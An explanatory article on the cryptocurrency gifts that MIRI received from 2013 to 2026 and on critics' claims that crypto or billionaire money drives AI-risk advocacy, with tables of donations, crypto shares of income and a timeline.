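# Cryptocurrency donations to MIRI and the claim that AI doom is crypto-funded

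## MIRI and the cryptocurrency gifts it received

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its central argument is that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its builders intend, and that building one anyway could cause human extinction. For most of its history, MIRI tried to solve this problem through mathematical research on questions such as how an agent can reason well about a world that contains the agent itself. From 2017, its researchers also ran programming experiments and kept many of their results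 unpublished.

MIRI (2025) says its main activity was technical research until about 2022 and has since been raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2024) explains that it scaled back its research ambitions while reconsidering its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and later began expanding two new teams, one for communications and one for technical governance. MIRI spent $5.1 million on research and $0.9 million on outreach in 2023 (*Independent Auditors' Report for 2024*, 2025), compared with $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach in 2025 (*Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*).

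MIRI received several of the largest gifts in its history in cryptocurrency, during the crypto booms of 2017 and 2021. Critics of AI-risk advocacy (research, campaigning and lobbying based on the view that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity) cite such donors as evidence that the cause is the project of a few rich people. Most of these gifts came before MIRI shifted to warning the public, so those donors were funding a small research group.

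### How a charity takes a gift of coins

A donor gives cryptocurrency by sending it to the charity's wallet address, a string of characters that works somewhat like an account number. No bank can reverse a mistake, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that accepts cryptocurrency, warns that donors permanently lose coins they send to the wrong address. The charity can keep the coins or sell them for ordinary money. Some charities leave the sale to an outside service such as Engiven, which, according to the University of Michigan, receives the coins and converts them to dollars.

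According to its auditors, MIRI records donated coins at their market price on the day they arrive. If it sells them later, it books any difference in price as a gain or a loss, separately from the donation. Until the end of 2024 it left unsold coins at their original value unless they had lost value, and since January 2025 it has restated them at the current price. The size of a crypto gift can therefore mean its value on the day it arrived or the money from its sale, and the two may differ widely if the charity waits to sell. At the end of 2025 MIRI still held 979,542 lumens, the currency of the Stellar payment network. It had first booked them at $126,085, and they were worth about $327,000 at the start of 2025 and $196,383 at the end.

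Tax gives some donors a reason to hand over the coins themselves. The US Internal Revenue Service has treated bitcoin as property since 2014, so an owner who sells at a profit owes capital gains tax. An owner who gives the coins to a charity avoids that tax and can still claim a deduction for the gift. NTI's *A Gift of Cryptocurrency*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, works through the case of a donor with $10,000 in coins, $9,000 of it untaxed gain:

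- If he gives $10,000 in cash, he saves $3,500 in income tax.
- If he gives the coins, he saves the same $3,500 and also avoids $2,142 in capital gains tax (23.8% of $9,000), for a total of $5,642.

The tax advantage grows with the gain, so it is largest for people who bought early and donate after a steep rise in price. However, these are American rules and cannot explain every gift below. MIRI counted its anonymous donor of May 2017 among its international supporters, and another large donor lived in Canada.

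### Three meanings of "crypto money"

People use the phrase "crypto money" for at least three things. A gift is *paid in crypto* if it arrived as cryptocurrency, however the donor became rich. A *crypto fortune* is wealth made from cryptocurrency, in whatever form its owner gives it away. Wealth is *held in crypto* if its owner made it some other way but kept it in cryptocurrency.

In December 2017, the professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other organizations, in partnership with the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving. MIRI received their contribution in bitcoin. They may have bought the bitcoin with poker winnings the month before, or bought it years earlier and profited as its price rose. MIRI does not report which, and the form of payment alone cannot show whether any of the money came from gains on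 cryptocurrency.

Counting only the gifts paid in cryptocurrency might miss money that came from crypto businesses. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits $132,226 to Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded, but MIRI does not specify whether the money arrived as coins or as dollars.

### The gifts, from 2013 to 2026

The table gives the main gifts from MIRI's own announcements, at the values MIRI reported.

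| Date | Donor | Form | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 fundraising year | Jed McCaleb | XRP | $525,000 |
| May 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | Ether (ETH) | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $763,970 or $764,970 |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Dan Smith, Tom Crowley, Martin Crowley | Bitcoin | $295,899 |
| 2018 | Second anonymous Ethereum investor | Not stated, probably crypto | $1.02 million |
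| May 2021 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | MKR | $15,592,829 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $4,378,159 |

McCaleb had created the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and the payment network Ripple, whose currency is XRP. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) places his gift in a fundraising year that ran from March 2013 through February 2014, and values it at the exchange rate when he gave it. The gift left MIRI with more XRP than it wanted in a diversified portfolio. In January 2014 MIRI (2014) offered to sell some to its supporters, both to reduce the holding and to bring new users to Ripple. By 27 March it had sold about a quarter of the XRP for roughly $227,000. At that rate the whole gift would have fetched around $900,000, though the price might not have lasted. MIRI now credits McCaleb with $773,137 in total, without a breakdown.

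The next large gifts came during the cryptocurrency boom of 2017. On 30 May an anonymous investor in Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether, sent MIRI $1.01 million. It was the largest single contribution MIRI had received until then, and MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) describes it as a surprise.

In December, with cryptocurrency prices near their peak, MIRI raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors in its annual fundraiser. The largest gift came from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who sent ether toward the end of the month. MIRI valued it at $763,970 when the fundraiser closed and at $764,970 in its later review of the year. The discrepancy seems most likely to be a typing error. Christian Calderon gave bitcoin worth $367,575, and Marius van Voorden gave $59,251 in cryptocurrency.

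The poker players agreed to match donations to MIRI up to $300,000, and donors reached that limit within two weeks. MIRI at first reported a match of $300,000 and later valued the bitcoin at $295,899. By MIRI's count, cryptocurrency made up 66% of the fundraiser's total, or about $1.65 million. Buterin, Calderon, van Voorden and the poker players account for all but about $165,000 of that, so smaller donors also gave cryptocurrency.

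In September 2018 MIRI (2018) announced $1.02 million from a donor it called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2". The donor lived in Canada and gave through a fund that Rethink Charity Forward had set up to let Canadian supporters give with a tax advantage. MIRI did not say whether the gift began as ether, but its totals for the year suggest that it counted the gift as cryptocurrency. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives crypto as 23% of just over $5.1 million in contributions, or about $1.2 million, and the other crypto gifts on record for 2018 total far less than that.

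Those other gifts were small because prices had fallen. Holders of cryptocurrency gave about 6% of the $951,817 that MIRI raised in its year-end campaign, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). More than $31,000 of the ether MIRI received that year came through an event run by WeTrust Spring, a donation platform. The event matched donations using a formula, devised by Buterin with Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, that gives heavy weight to the number of donors as well as the amount they give. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the runner-up, and got over 91% of the matching pool. Poker players also matched $229,000 in gifts to MIRI that winter, but MIRI did not report the currency, so the sum cannot safely be counted as cryptocurrency.

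MIRI received no large crypto gift during the following year's fundraiser. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports $601,120 raised and no donation above $100,000. Some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. MIRI listed this among several possible reasons for the result, including its policy of keeping research unpublished, and did not claim to know how much each mattered. The donors' statements are direct testimony that the timing of some gifts depended on the market.

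The 2018 and 2019 posts don't mention a gift from Buterin, but when MIRI announced his 2021 gift, it said that he had already given more than $1 million. MIRI's list of contributors, last updated on 30 April 2026, puts his total at $5,411,216. Subtracting the 2021 gift leaves about $1.03 million, and the December 2017 gift accounts for roughly $765,000 of that. The public record doesn't give a date or currency for the remaining $268,000 or so. Some of it may not be his own money, because MIRI's total for each donor includes matching funds that the donor's gifts attracted.

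Announcements from 2020 include one further gift, $1.46 million from a cryptocurrency fortune, that never took place. MIRI (2020) reported a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. MIRI attributed $1.46 million of the grant to a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges. Karnofsky (2019) added a correction to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, stating that Open Philanthropy never received any money from Delo and that Moskovitz and Tuna covered the whole amount. MIRI's *April 2020 newsletter* (2020) carries a similar correction and confirms that the size of the grant did not change.

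### The gifts of May 2021

In May 2021, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, the largest gift it had received at the time. MKR is a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a currency pegged to the dollar. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each, as it reported in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*.

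The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 through 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant. MIRI had already sold the tokens, so later changes in the price of MKR did not affect the amount it could spend.

The schedule also made money from the 2021 boom available in a different period of MIRI's work. At the end of 2024 MIRI held $6,085,297 that it could not yet spend because of time restrictions, and a year later it held no such restricted funds. The last and largest installment became available in 2025, the first year in which MIRI spent more on outreach than on research. The accounts do not match individual gifts to expenses, so they cannot establish that the MKR money paid for the public campaign, but it did help keep MIRI solvent while the campaign got under way.

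MIRI has published two incompatible accounts of who gave the MKR. Its 2021 announcement identified the donor as the investor who had sent $1.01 million in ether in 2017. Its current *Transparency and Financials* page credits the 2021 gift to an investor who had also given in 2018, and lists the 2017 donor as someone else. The page already said this in November 2024. It is not clear which account is correct, since the announcement dates from the time of the gift but the later version has stood for well over a year. On either account, two people made the three anonymous gifts of 2017, 2018 and 2021, and one of them gave about $16.6 million.

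Buterin sent MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before MIRI announced the MKR donation. MIRI described his gift as another surprise. He separately gave Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency, to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks.

Cryptocurrency donations then almost stopped. MIRI's accounts show $9,582 in 2023, $9,998 in 2024 and $118,510 in 2025. In 2026 MIRI added another anonymous Ethereum investor to its list of donors who have given at least $500,000. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $2.9 million from an unnamed donor who approached MIRI in January. This may well be the same person, since the list shows no other anonymous donor for that year, but MIRI has not confirmed it or said whether the money came as ether or dollars.

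## What critics say the crypto money shows, and how they are answered

The best-known critics of the money behind AI-risk advocacy hardly mention MIRI's crypto gifts. They object to the influence of a few very rich donors, only some of whom made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, and most of their arguments would still apply if all the money had come from Facebook shares. The critics disagree about what the donors have achieved. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru believes the donors have drawn AI research away from harms that people already suffer. David Sacks, who was the White House adviser on AI and crypto when he made his argument in 2025, believes they have turned Americans against AI.

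### Donors and the direction of research

Gebru founded the research institute DAIR after Google, by her account, fired her for raising concerns about language models. In November 2022 she published an op-ed in *Wired* under the title "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She listed Vitalik Buterin, Ben Delo and Sam Bankman-Fried, who all made fortunes in crypto, among the billionaires paying for work to prevent an AI apocalypse, and argued that their money steers AI research. (Delo's money never reached MIRI through the 2020 grant that he was supposed to share.)

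Gebru explained how the steering works in a 2023 conversation with philosopher Émile Torres, which appears in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Ten years earlier, she said, people who worried about superintelligence were on the fringe of the field, and a working researcher could ignore them. Then their donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies such as Anthropic, and researchers who needed funding increasingly had to accept these donors' priorities, or at least deal with people who held them. Gebru would rather see attention go to workers who filter disturbing text for chatbot companies, artists whose work those companies take, and people whom police wrongly accuse because of faulty face recognition.

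Gebru also argues that the cause appeals to billionaires because they can help save humanity from a future catastrophe without having to examine how they made their money or how they treat their employees. On this account, the donors can be entirely sincere. They hear about many worthy causes and tend to fund the one that requires the least of them, so that cause grows.

The difficulty is that Gebru and Torres group people who want to build powerful AI with people who want to stop it. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously), and argue that promises of an AI utopia and warnings of an AI apocalypse come from the same movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes their paper. The wealthy figures Gebru and Torres name include Buterin, Bankman-Fried, Peter Thiel, Jaan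 Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, but also Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, and they put the group's combined contributions at tens of billions of dollars.

Much of that money cannot be funding for warnings of AI doom. Brennan points out in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and holds people who would delay it responsible for preventable deaths, while Yudkowsky wants research to pause indefinitely. Brennan grants that the two share unusual assumptions, for example that AI will largely determine the future. Gebru's case is therefore fairly strong as an account of how a handful of technology fortunes shaped the AI industry, but it is much less relevant to MIRI, a nonprofit that wants the industry to stop.

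### Shared believers

Amy Castor and David Gerard, who write sceptically about cryptocurrency, focus more on people than on payments. In *Crypto collapse?* (2023), they describe investors moving from crypto into AI as crypto prices fell, with similar promises and often the same promoters. They add that cryptocurrency and AI doom are "already close friends", and their evidence is that Bankman-Fried, his colleague Caroline Ellison, Buterin and many other Ethereum people believe in the danger from AI.

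They do not mention the ether or the MKR. The only MIRI funder they name is Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the start of his donations between 2004 and 2009. Bitcoin appeared in January 2009, so his early support cannot have come from a crypto fortune.

The overlap critics describe is real. MIRI counts Ethereum investors among its largest contributors, and in February 2023 Yudkowsky gave one of his bleakest public accounts of AI on Bankless, a cryptocurrency show. But an overlap in membership does not show whether the belief or the money came first. Someone might get rich from ether and then take up AI risk because their friends talk about it, or they might already worry about AI before getting rich. Bankman-Fried seems to be an example of the second, since Gebru herself says effective altruists persuaded him to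 earn a fortune in order to give it away. If so, the movement's ideas helped produce the crypto money.

Castor and Gerard call Yudkowsky "completely sincere" and do not think he is running a scam. They direct the charge of grift at people who use talk of doom to distract from climate change and worsening working conditions. The remaining argument against MIRI is that some of its supporters fell for crypto, so perhaps they have fallen for the claim of AI doom too. That might make a reader more cautious about the supporters' opinions, but it is a poor guide to MIRI's reasoning, because the supporters did not write it.

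### Building a movement from the top

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has done the most detailed work on the funding. In her review of 2023 for Techdirt, she says a small subculture came to dominate public discussion of AI because organizations linked to effective altruism had been funding it since 2014, with Open Philanthropy by far the main source.

Weiss-Blatt's best examples are two open letters. In March 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A second letter, from the Center for AI Safety, compared the risk from AI to those from pandemics and nuclear war. She attributes nearly 90% of FLI's funds to Elon Musk and over 90% of the Center's to Open Philanthropy. Newspaper readers would have seen hundreds of eminent signatures on each letter but probably not known that one donor supplied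 most of the budget of the group behind it.

The money clearly paid for organizations that were ready to act. It is less certain that it also explains why people listened, and Weiss-Blatt's own chronology suggests another cause. The funding had gone on for years without much public effect. Attention rose sharply only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and again in February 2023, when a *New York Times* columnist published his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She also notes that many who signed FLI's pause letter did not believe that AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

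Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports a post in which Sacks built on Weiss-Blatt's research to blame a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires for manufacturing public distrust of AI. The donors she identifies include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and she estimates their combined spending at more than $1 billion. Sacks also pointed to a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, against 39% in the United States.

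The poll does not support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much donors spend on AI-risk groups. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the spending, or compare people who had seen the campaigns with people who had not, but Roytburg reports no such comparison from Sacks. In the same article, Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, objected that most people's worries about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had spent a fortune making the public afraid of extinction, one would expect extinction to rank higher among its fears.

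Open Philanthropy rejected the description of its work. A spokesperson told Roytburg that it sees AI as a source of both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing them. Some of its money has gone to technical research, which does little to frighten the public.

None of these arguments depends on cryptocurrency. The largest donor Weiss-Blatt identifies made his fortune at Facebook. By August 2026 critics were worried about a new source of money. Pirate Wires' *meet effective altruism's new kingmakers* (2026) warns that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be able to sell shares pledged to philanthropy, worth well over $100 billion at recent valuations.

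### Who cites the gifts to MIRI

Gebru, Castor and Gerard, Weiss-Blatt and Sacks do not appear to base their arguments on any of MIRI's crypto gifts. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about these ideologies from Gebru's institute, DAIR, instead highlights Buterin's far larger crypto gift to FLI. Size and timing may be part of the reason. MIRI was a small research group when its gifts arrived, while FLI was lobbying governments by the time the press noticed its money.

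A personal blog post from around the time of MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser cites the two gifts MIRI received in May 2021. The blogger infers that MIRI depends on a few rich donors and could not survive in its present form on small contributions. That claim is about MIRI's budget, and it could be true even if the donors had no effect on what MIRI says.

### Whether a donor's wealth bears on the argument

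Adelstein's main reply to critics who point to wealthy donors is that some rich people think AI is dangerous, and this is no argument against the view. Brennan makes a similar argument against Torres: people who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, and people who don't expect this will worry less. Examining either side's ideology or finances will not settle this factual disagreement.

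This seems right as far as arguments go. Anyone can check MIRI's central claim by looking for a reliable way to control AI more capable than people, or for a flaw in the argument that existing methods will fail. The result doesn't depend on whether a poker player or a token holder paid for the paper.

Torres is one of the fiercest critics of the donors and their philosophy but, according to Brennan, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres's reasons differ from MIRI's, so it seems possible to reach a similar policy while opposing nearly everyone who funds it.

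The critics can fairly answer that few people examine the arguments. A senator or a newspaper editor usually goes by how many experts are worried and how respectable they seem, and money can change both. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes press reporting on one example. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND more than $5 million for research on existential risk from AI. That same month, a senior RAND scientist close to effective altruism outlined a plan to persuade Congress to require licenses for advanced AI systems. He may well have held that view before the grant and would have argued for it without the money. But people in Washington will listen to a proposal from RAND that they would ignore from a blogger, and the grant helped RAND work on the subject.

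Funding also affects how much weight agreement deserves. If 50 organizations independently conclude that AI could cause extinction, their agreement is meaningful evidence. But the other 49 add very little to the first if one funder picked them all because they already held that view. Adelstein calls the field more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest, and Roytburg notes that the hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. However, the problem arises even without coordination if the same few donors decided which groups would exist.

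This objection also applies to Adelstein's argument that even AI developers see a few-percent chance of extinction. He is appealing to what experts believe, so it matters who pays them. Developers at AI companies do not generally depend on AI-risk charities for their salaries, so their worry is stronger evidence than a grantee's. Gebru and Torres would answer that the companies also benefit from this worry. In Jaiswal's summary of their paper, a company that talks about existential risk can present itself as a safety organization and avoid responsibility for harms its products already cause.

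A reader impressed by the number of groups warning about AI should be somewhat less impressed after learning who funds them, but the funding is no reason to conclude that AI is safe. Sacks's views call for similar caution because he is a venture capitalist with close ties to the industry he defends, though those ties don't refute him either.

### Which came first

If crypto donors had created the message, it should have appeared after their money did. The dates run the other way.

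| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found MIRI under its earlier name |
| Early 2000s | Yudkowsky grows worried that superhuman AI could destroy humanity |
| 2004–2009 | Thiel becomes a donor |
| 2009 | Bitcoin begins |
| 2013 fundraising year | McCaleb gives MIRI $525,000 in XRP |
| 2015 | Ethereum begins |
| 2017 | MIRI receives its first large gifts in ether |
| 2021 | MIRI receives the MKR and Buterin's $4.4 million in ether |
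| From about 2022 | MIRI turns from research to public warning |

Before MIRI began warning people about AI, it had a project to design a programming language that would help create a superhuman AI, according to Timelines Wiki. Torres, speaking to Truthdig, thinks Yudkowsky's views shifted in the early 2000s, when he came to see that such an AI might destroy humanity instead of bringing about a wonderful future. Torres gives no exact year, but the early 2000s were well before Bitcoin. Torres is a critic of MIRI and so has no motive to make the warnings look older than they are.

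Weiss-Blatt has collected more evidence that the concern with AI came early, though for a different purpose. In her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that effective altruism's leaders cared about AI from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. She quotes a 2012 post in which William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote that existential risk dwarfs poverty for anyone who takes the arguments about it seriously. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only for bringing people to "the actual plot". If Weiss-Blatt is right, the leaders had settled on their priorities before Ethereum existed.

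This rules out the simplest version of the charge, that crypto investors created the belief with their money, but not the more plausible version, that they greatly amplified a belief that already existed. MIRI turned to warning the public soon after the 2021 gifts, when it still had much of the MKR money to spend.

Yet the pattern of MIRI's income does not suggest that it changed its message to suit its donors. Cryptocurrency gifts had almost stopped by 2023, just as the warnings became MIRI's main output. MIRI later said it had been highly uncertain how much support to expect from its December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, partly because its strategy had changed so much. If it had tailored its message to donors, it would presumably have had a better idea.

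### Conditions on the gifts

The only condition MIRI has published on a large crypto gift is a yearly limit on spending from the MKR donation. That limit could not have given the donor much leverage later, because MIRI had already received and sold the tokens. In its announcement of that gift and Buterin's, MIRI described no conditions on what it should research or tell the public. It also described no such conditions on the January 2026 gift from an unnamed donor, saying only that the donor wanted to complete the fundraiser's goal.

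Such posts would not reveal private understandings, and donors can influence a charity without imposing conditions. A director who hopes for another gift may avoid offending the donor. MIRI does pay attention to this source of income. In a footnote, it suggests that weak cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 may have reduced giving, since crypto-linked donors had given substantially in past boom years.

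Some of MIRI's critics apply the same reasoning to its leaders' jobs. They say that if Yudkowsky announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would stop and he would lose his job. That is probably true, but the same is true of nearly anyone who works for a cause, and of anyone at an AI company who announced that the risk was very high.

One crypto gift may have weakened this incentive. Yudkowsky has said that he personally received a one-time gift of appreciated cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, and that he understood it was partly meant to give him enough savings to fall back on. People who discussed it online put it at about $1 million. A defender can say that he can now afford to change his mind, while a critic can say that he owes his financial security to a crypto investor who liked what he was already saying. Both could be right, and the gift alone does not show which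 effect is larger.

Buterin's experience with FLI suggests that even a very large gift may give the donor little control. He has said that FLI persuaded him in 2021 with a broad plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks. By March 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he was publicly warning that its approach to AI had become authoritarian.

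## How much of MIRI's money was cryptocurrency

About 38% of the money MIRI received in gifts and grants from 2010 through 2025 came as cryptocurrency. More than four-fifths of that crypto came from two gifts in May 2021, and excluding 2021, the share falls to about 11%. These percentages are calculated from MIRI's announcements, tax returns and audited accounts, and leave out small crypto gifts in years for which MIRI gave no figure.

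### The share in each year

The table below uses contributions to MIRI, which include grants but not investment income. The figures for 2010 to 2024 come from MIRI's annual Form 990 filings with the Internal Revenue Service, as collected on the page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* in ProPublica's nonprofit database. The 2025 figure comes from MIRI's *Financial Statements* for that year.

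| Year | Contributions | Paid in crypto | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $525,000 | 33–39% |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $2.5–2.7 million | 42–46% |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | About $1.2 million | 21–23% |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | No large gift known | Probably small |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | No large gift known | Probably small |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $20.0–20.5 million | 77–79% |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | At most $25,000 | Under 2% |
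| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $9,582 | 0.8% |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $9,998 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | $118,510 | 5.2% |

The lower estimates add up to $24.3 million in cryptocurrency, or 38% of the $63.9 million in contributions MIRI has received since 2010. The higher estimates would raise that share to 39%.

MIRI's own figure for the cryptocurrency share in 2013 is 33%, all of it from Jed McCaleb's $525,000 gift of XRP. That gift would be 39% of the contributions on MIRI's tax return for that year. The percentages probably differ because MIRI's fundraising year ended in February.

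MIRI reported raising $5,849,500 in 2017, with about 42% of it, or $2.46 million, in cryptocurrency. The remaining $3.4 million was 1.5 times everything MIRI had raised in 2016, so 2017 would have been a record year even without cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy increased its giving from $500,000 in 2016 to $1.25 million in 2017, which accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in MIRI's non-crypto income, assuming little of the 2016 money was crypto.

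The 42% may be slightly too low. The December fundraiser brought in about $1.65 million in crypto, 66% of what it raised. Adding the $1.01 million in ether from May gives $2.66 million, or 46% of the year's total. MIRI does not explain the gap of about $200,000, though some gifts started in December may have arrived in January.

The 66% figure covered only one month at MIRI, so it excluded the $1.25 million MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy in October and all funding for other groups working on AI risk. It became better known than the 42% figure because a headline on the cryptocurrency site Bitcoin.com presented it as crypto's share of all funding "to Stop the AI Apocalypse".

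MIRI put the crypto share for 2018 at 23%, but its tax return, as reproduced on Siviq's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists only $208,943 in noncash gifts, or 4% of contributions. Most of this was 135 gifts, worth $189,003, that MIRI classed as miscellaneous securities and that may well have been cryptocurrency. The noncash total doesn't include the $1.02 million from the second anonymous Ethereum investor, probably because it came through a Canadian fund and reached MIRI as ordinary money. Adding it to the $189,003 gives $1.21 million, which is very close to a 23% share. The noncash line on a tax return can therefore omit most of the crypto donated to a charity if an intermediary sells the coins first.

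Between 77% and 80% of MIRI's 2021 contributions came as cryptocurrency. The lower figure is based on the $19,970,988 that MIRI reported for the proceeds of the MKR sale and the value of Buterin's ether combined. The upper figure is based on the $20,584,938 that Intellispect, another site that publishes tax data, lists for noncash gifts of every kind, including any stock.

The cryptocurrency share was probably about 79%, because MIRI seems to have recorded the MKR at more than its sale price of $15,592,829. Under the donor's schedule, $10 million became available by the end of 2024, so $5,592,829 should have remained restricted. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) shows $6,085,297, which is $492,468 more. According to ProPublica, MIRI lost almost the same amount, $495,133, on sales of assets in 2021. The simplest explanation is that the tokens were worth about $16.1 million when they arrived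 and lost 3% of their value before MIRI sold them.

The figure for 2022 is an upper limit. MIRI reported on its tax form that it did not receive more than $25,000 in noncash gifts that year, according to the data in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*.

### Crypto donors compared with Open Philanthropy

The main crypto gifts that MIRI itemized for 2017 and 2021 add up to about $22.4 million. At least 93% of this came from Buterin and the anonymous MKR donor. That share rises to 97% if the MKR donor also gave the ether in May 2017, as MIRI first reported. The total omits McCaleb's XRP, the 2018 gift from Canada and many smaller donations. It includes $295,899 in bitcoin from poker players who may not have made their money in crypto.

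Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $14,758,050 by November 2021, and the total listed on the EA Forum was still just over $14.7 million in July 2022. The itemized crypto gifts were worth about one and a half times as much. Without the single MKR gift, however, the crypto total drops to $6.8 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave.

Open Philanthropy's money also came more regularly. When Open Philanthropy awarded its two-year grant in 2020, MIRI expected to receive $4.38 million a year from it, including the rest of an earlier grant. That was roughly 60% of MIRI's planned budget for 2020 and 2021. Just before the MKR donation, MIRI's dominant donor was therefore Open Philanthropy, whose money came from a Facebook fortune.

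### The grant that Ben Delo did not pay for

The 2020 grant was also the one that MIRI first credited partly to Ben Delo of BitMEX. Delo had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. In November 2019 Karnofsky announced that Delo would at first provide about $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to distribute. The money was for work on the long-term future, including AI risk and preparing for pandemics.

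Open Philanthropy then told a few organizations, including MIRI, that Delo was paying part of their grants, before it had received anything from him.

When the partnership collapsed, Moskovitz and Tuna paid Delo's share, so he contributed nothing to MIRI's grant. A total based on MIRI's original announcement would overstate its crypto money by $1.46 million, or about 6%.

Open Philanthropy's correction covers only money that was supposed to pass through it. Delo also worked with Longview Philanthropy, which advised him and looked for projects he might support, so he may have funded other work on AI risk.

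### Money from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies

MIRI received $132,226 from Alameda Research, one of Bankman-Fried's companies. That is about 0.2% of MIRI's contributions since 2010, and all but $19,000 of the Alameda money was already on MIRI's list in November 2021.

It is less clear whether MIRI also took money from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's main charity for work on the long-term future, the FTX Future Fund, made its grants in 2022 and closed when the exchange collapsed that November. Neither FTX nor the fund appears on MIRI's list of donors who have given at least $500,000. A smaller grant is possible, but it would have been part of the $1.6 million MIRI received from all its donors that year.

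### What the gifts paid for

The 2017 gifts helped MIRI grow faster than it had planned. MIRI had set three targets for that December's fundraiser:

- $625,000 to meet its basic needs, though it would probably have had to slow or stop hiring in 2019
- $850,000 to roughly double its research staff over two years
- $1.25 million to hire faster and pay higher salaries where necessary

About $850,000 of the money raised in the fundraiser was not cryptocurrency. That alone was just about enough to reach MIRI's middle target, although the poker players' offer to match donations in bitcoin probably attracted some of the non-crypto donations.

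MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.7 million in 2018 and $6.1 million in 2019. The crypto gifts of 2017 and 2018 came to about $3.6 million, enough to cover at most 37% of its combined spending in 2018 and 2019.

MIRI was already shrinking when the 2021 gifts arrived, having begun to scale back its research in late 2020. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, called the research push of 2020 and 2021 a good bet that produced essentially nothing. That push was under way before the MKR arrived, so earlier donors, especially Open Philanthropy, must have paid for much of it.

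The gifts mostly went into reserves. MIRI's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) grew from $9.6 million at the end of 2020 to $29.6 million a year later. That $20.1 million increase almost equals the value of the two crypto gifts, so the rest of MIRI's income roughly covered its spending that year.

From 2022 through 2025, MIRI funded itself mainly from those reserves. It spent $26.4 million and received $5.7 million in gifts and grants, about a fifth of what it spent. MIRI keeps most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, which lost value in 2022 but earned $4.8 million over the following three years, more than donors gave in those three years.

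MIRI came to depend on the 2021 gifts. Without them, if its spending and its donations from everyone else had stayed the same, its remaining $9.6 million in assets would have fallen to about $0.2 million by the end of 2023, according to a rough calculation that ignores investment returns. In practice, MIRI would surely have asked for donations or cut its budget. It ran no fundraisers from 2020 through 2024, which it attributes to the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research plans. The gifts therefore gave MIRI several years to change its strategy without first persuading new donors.

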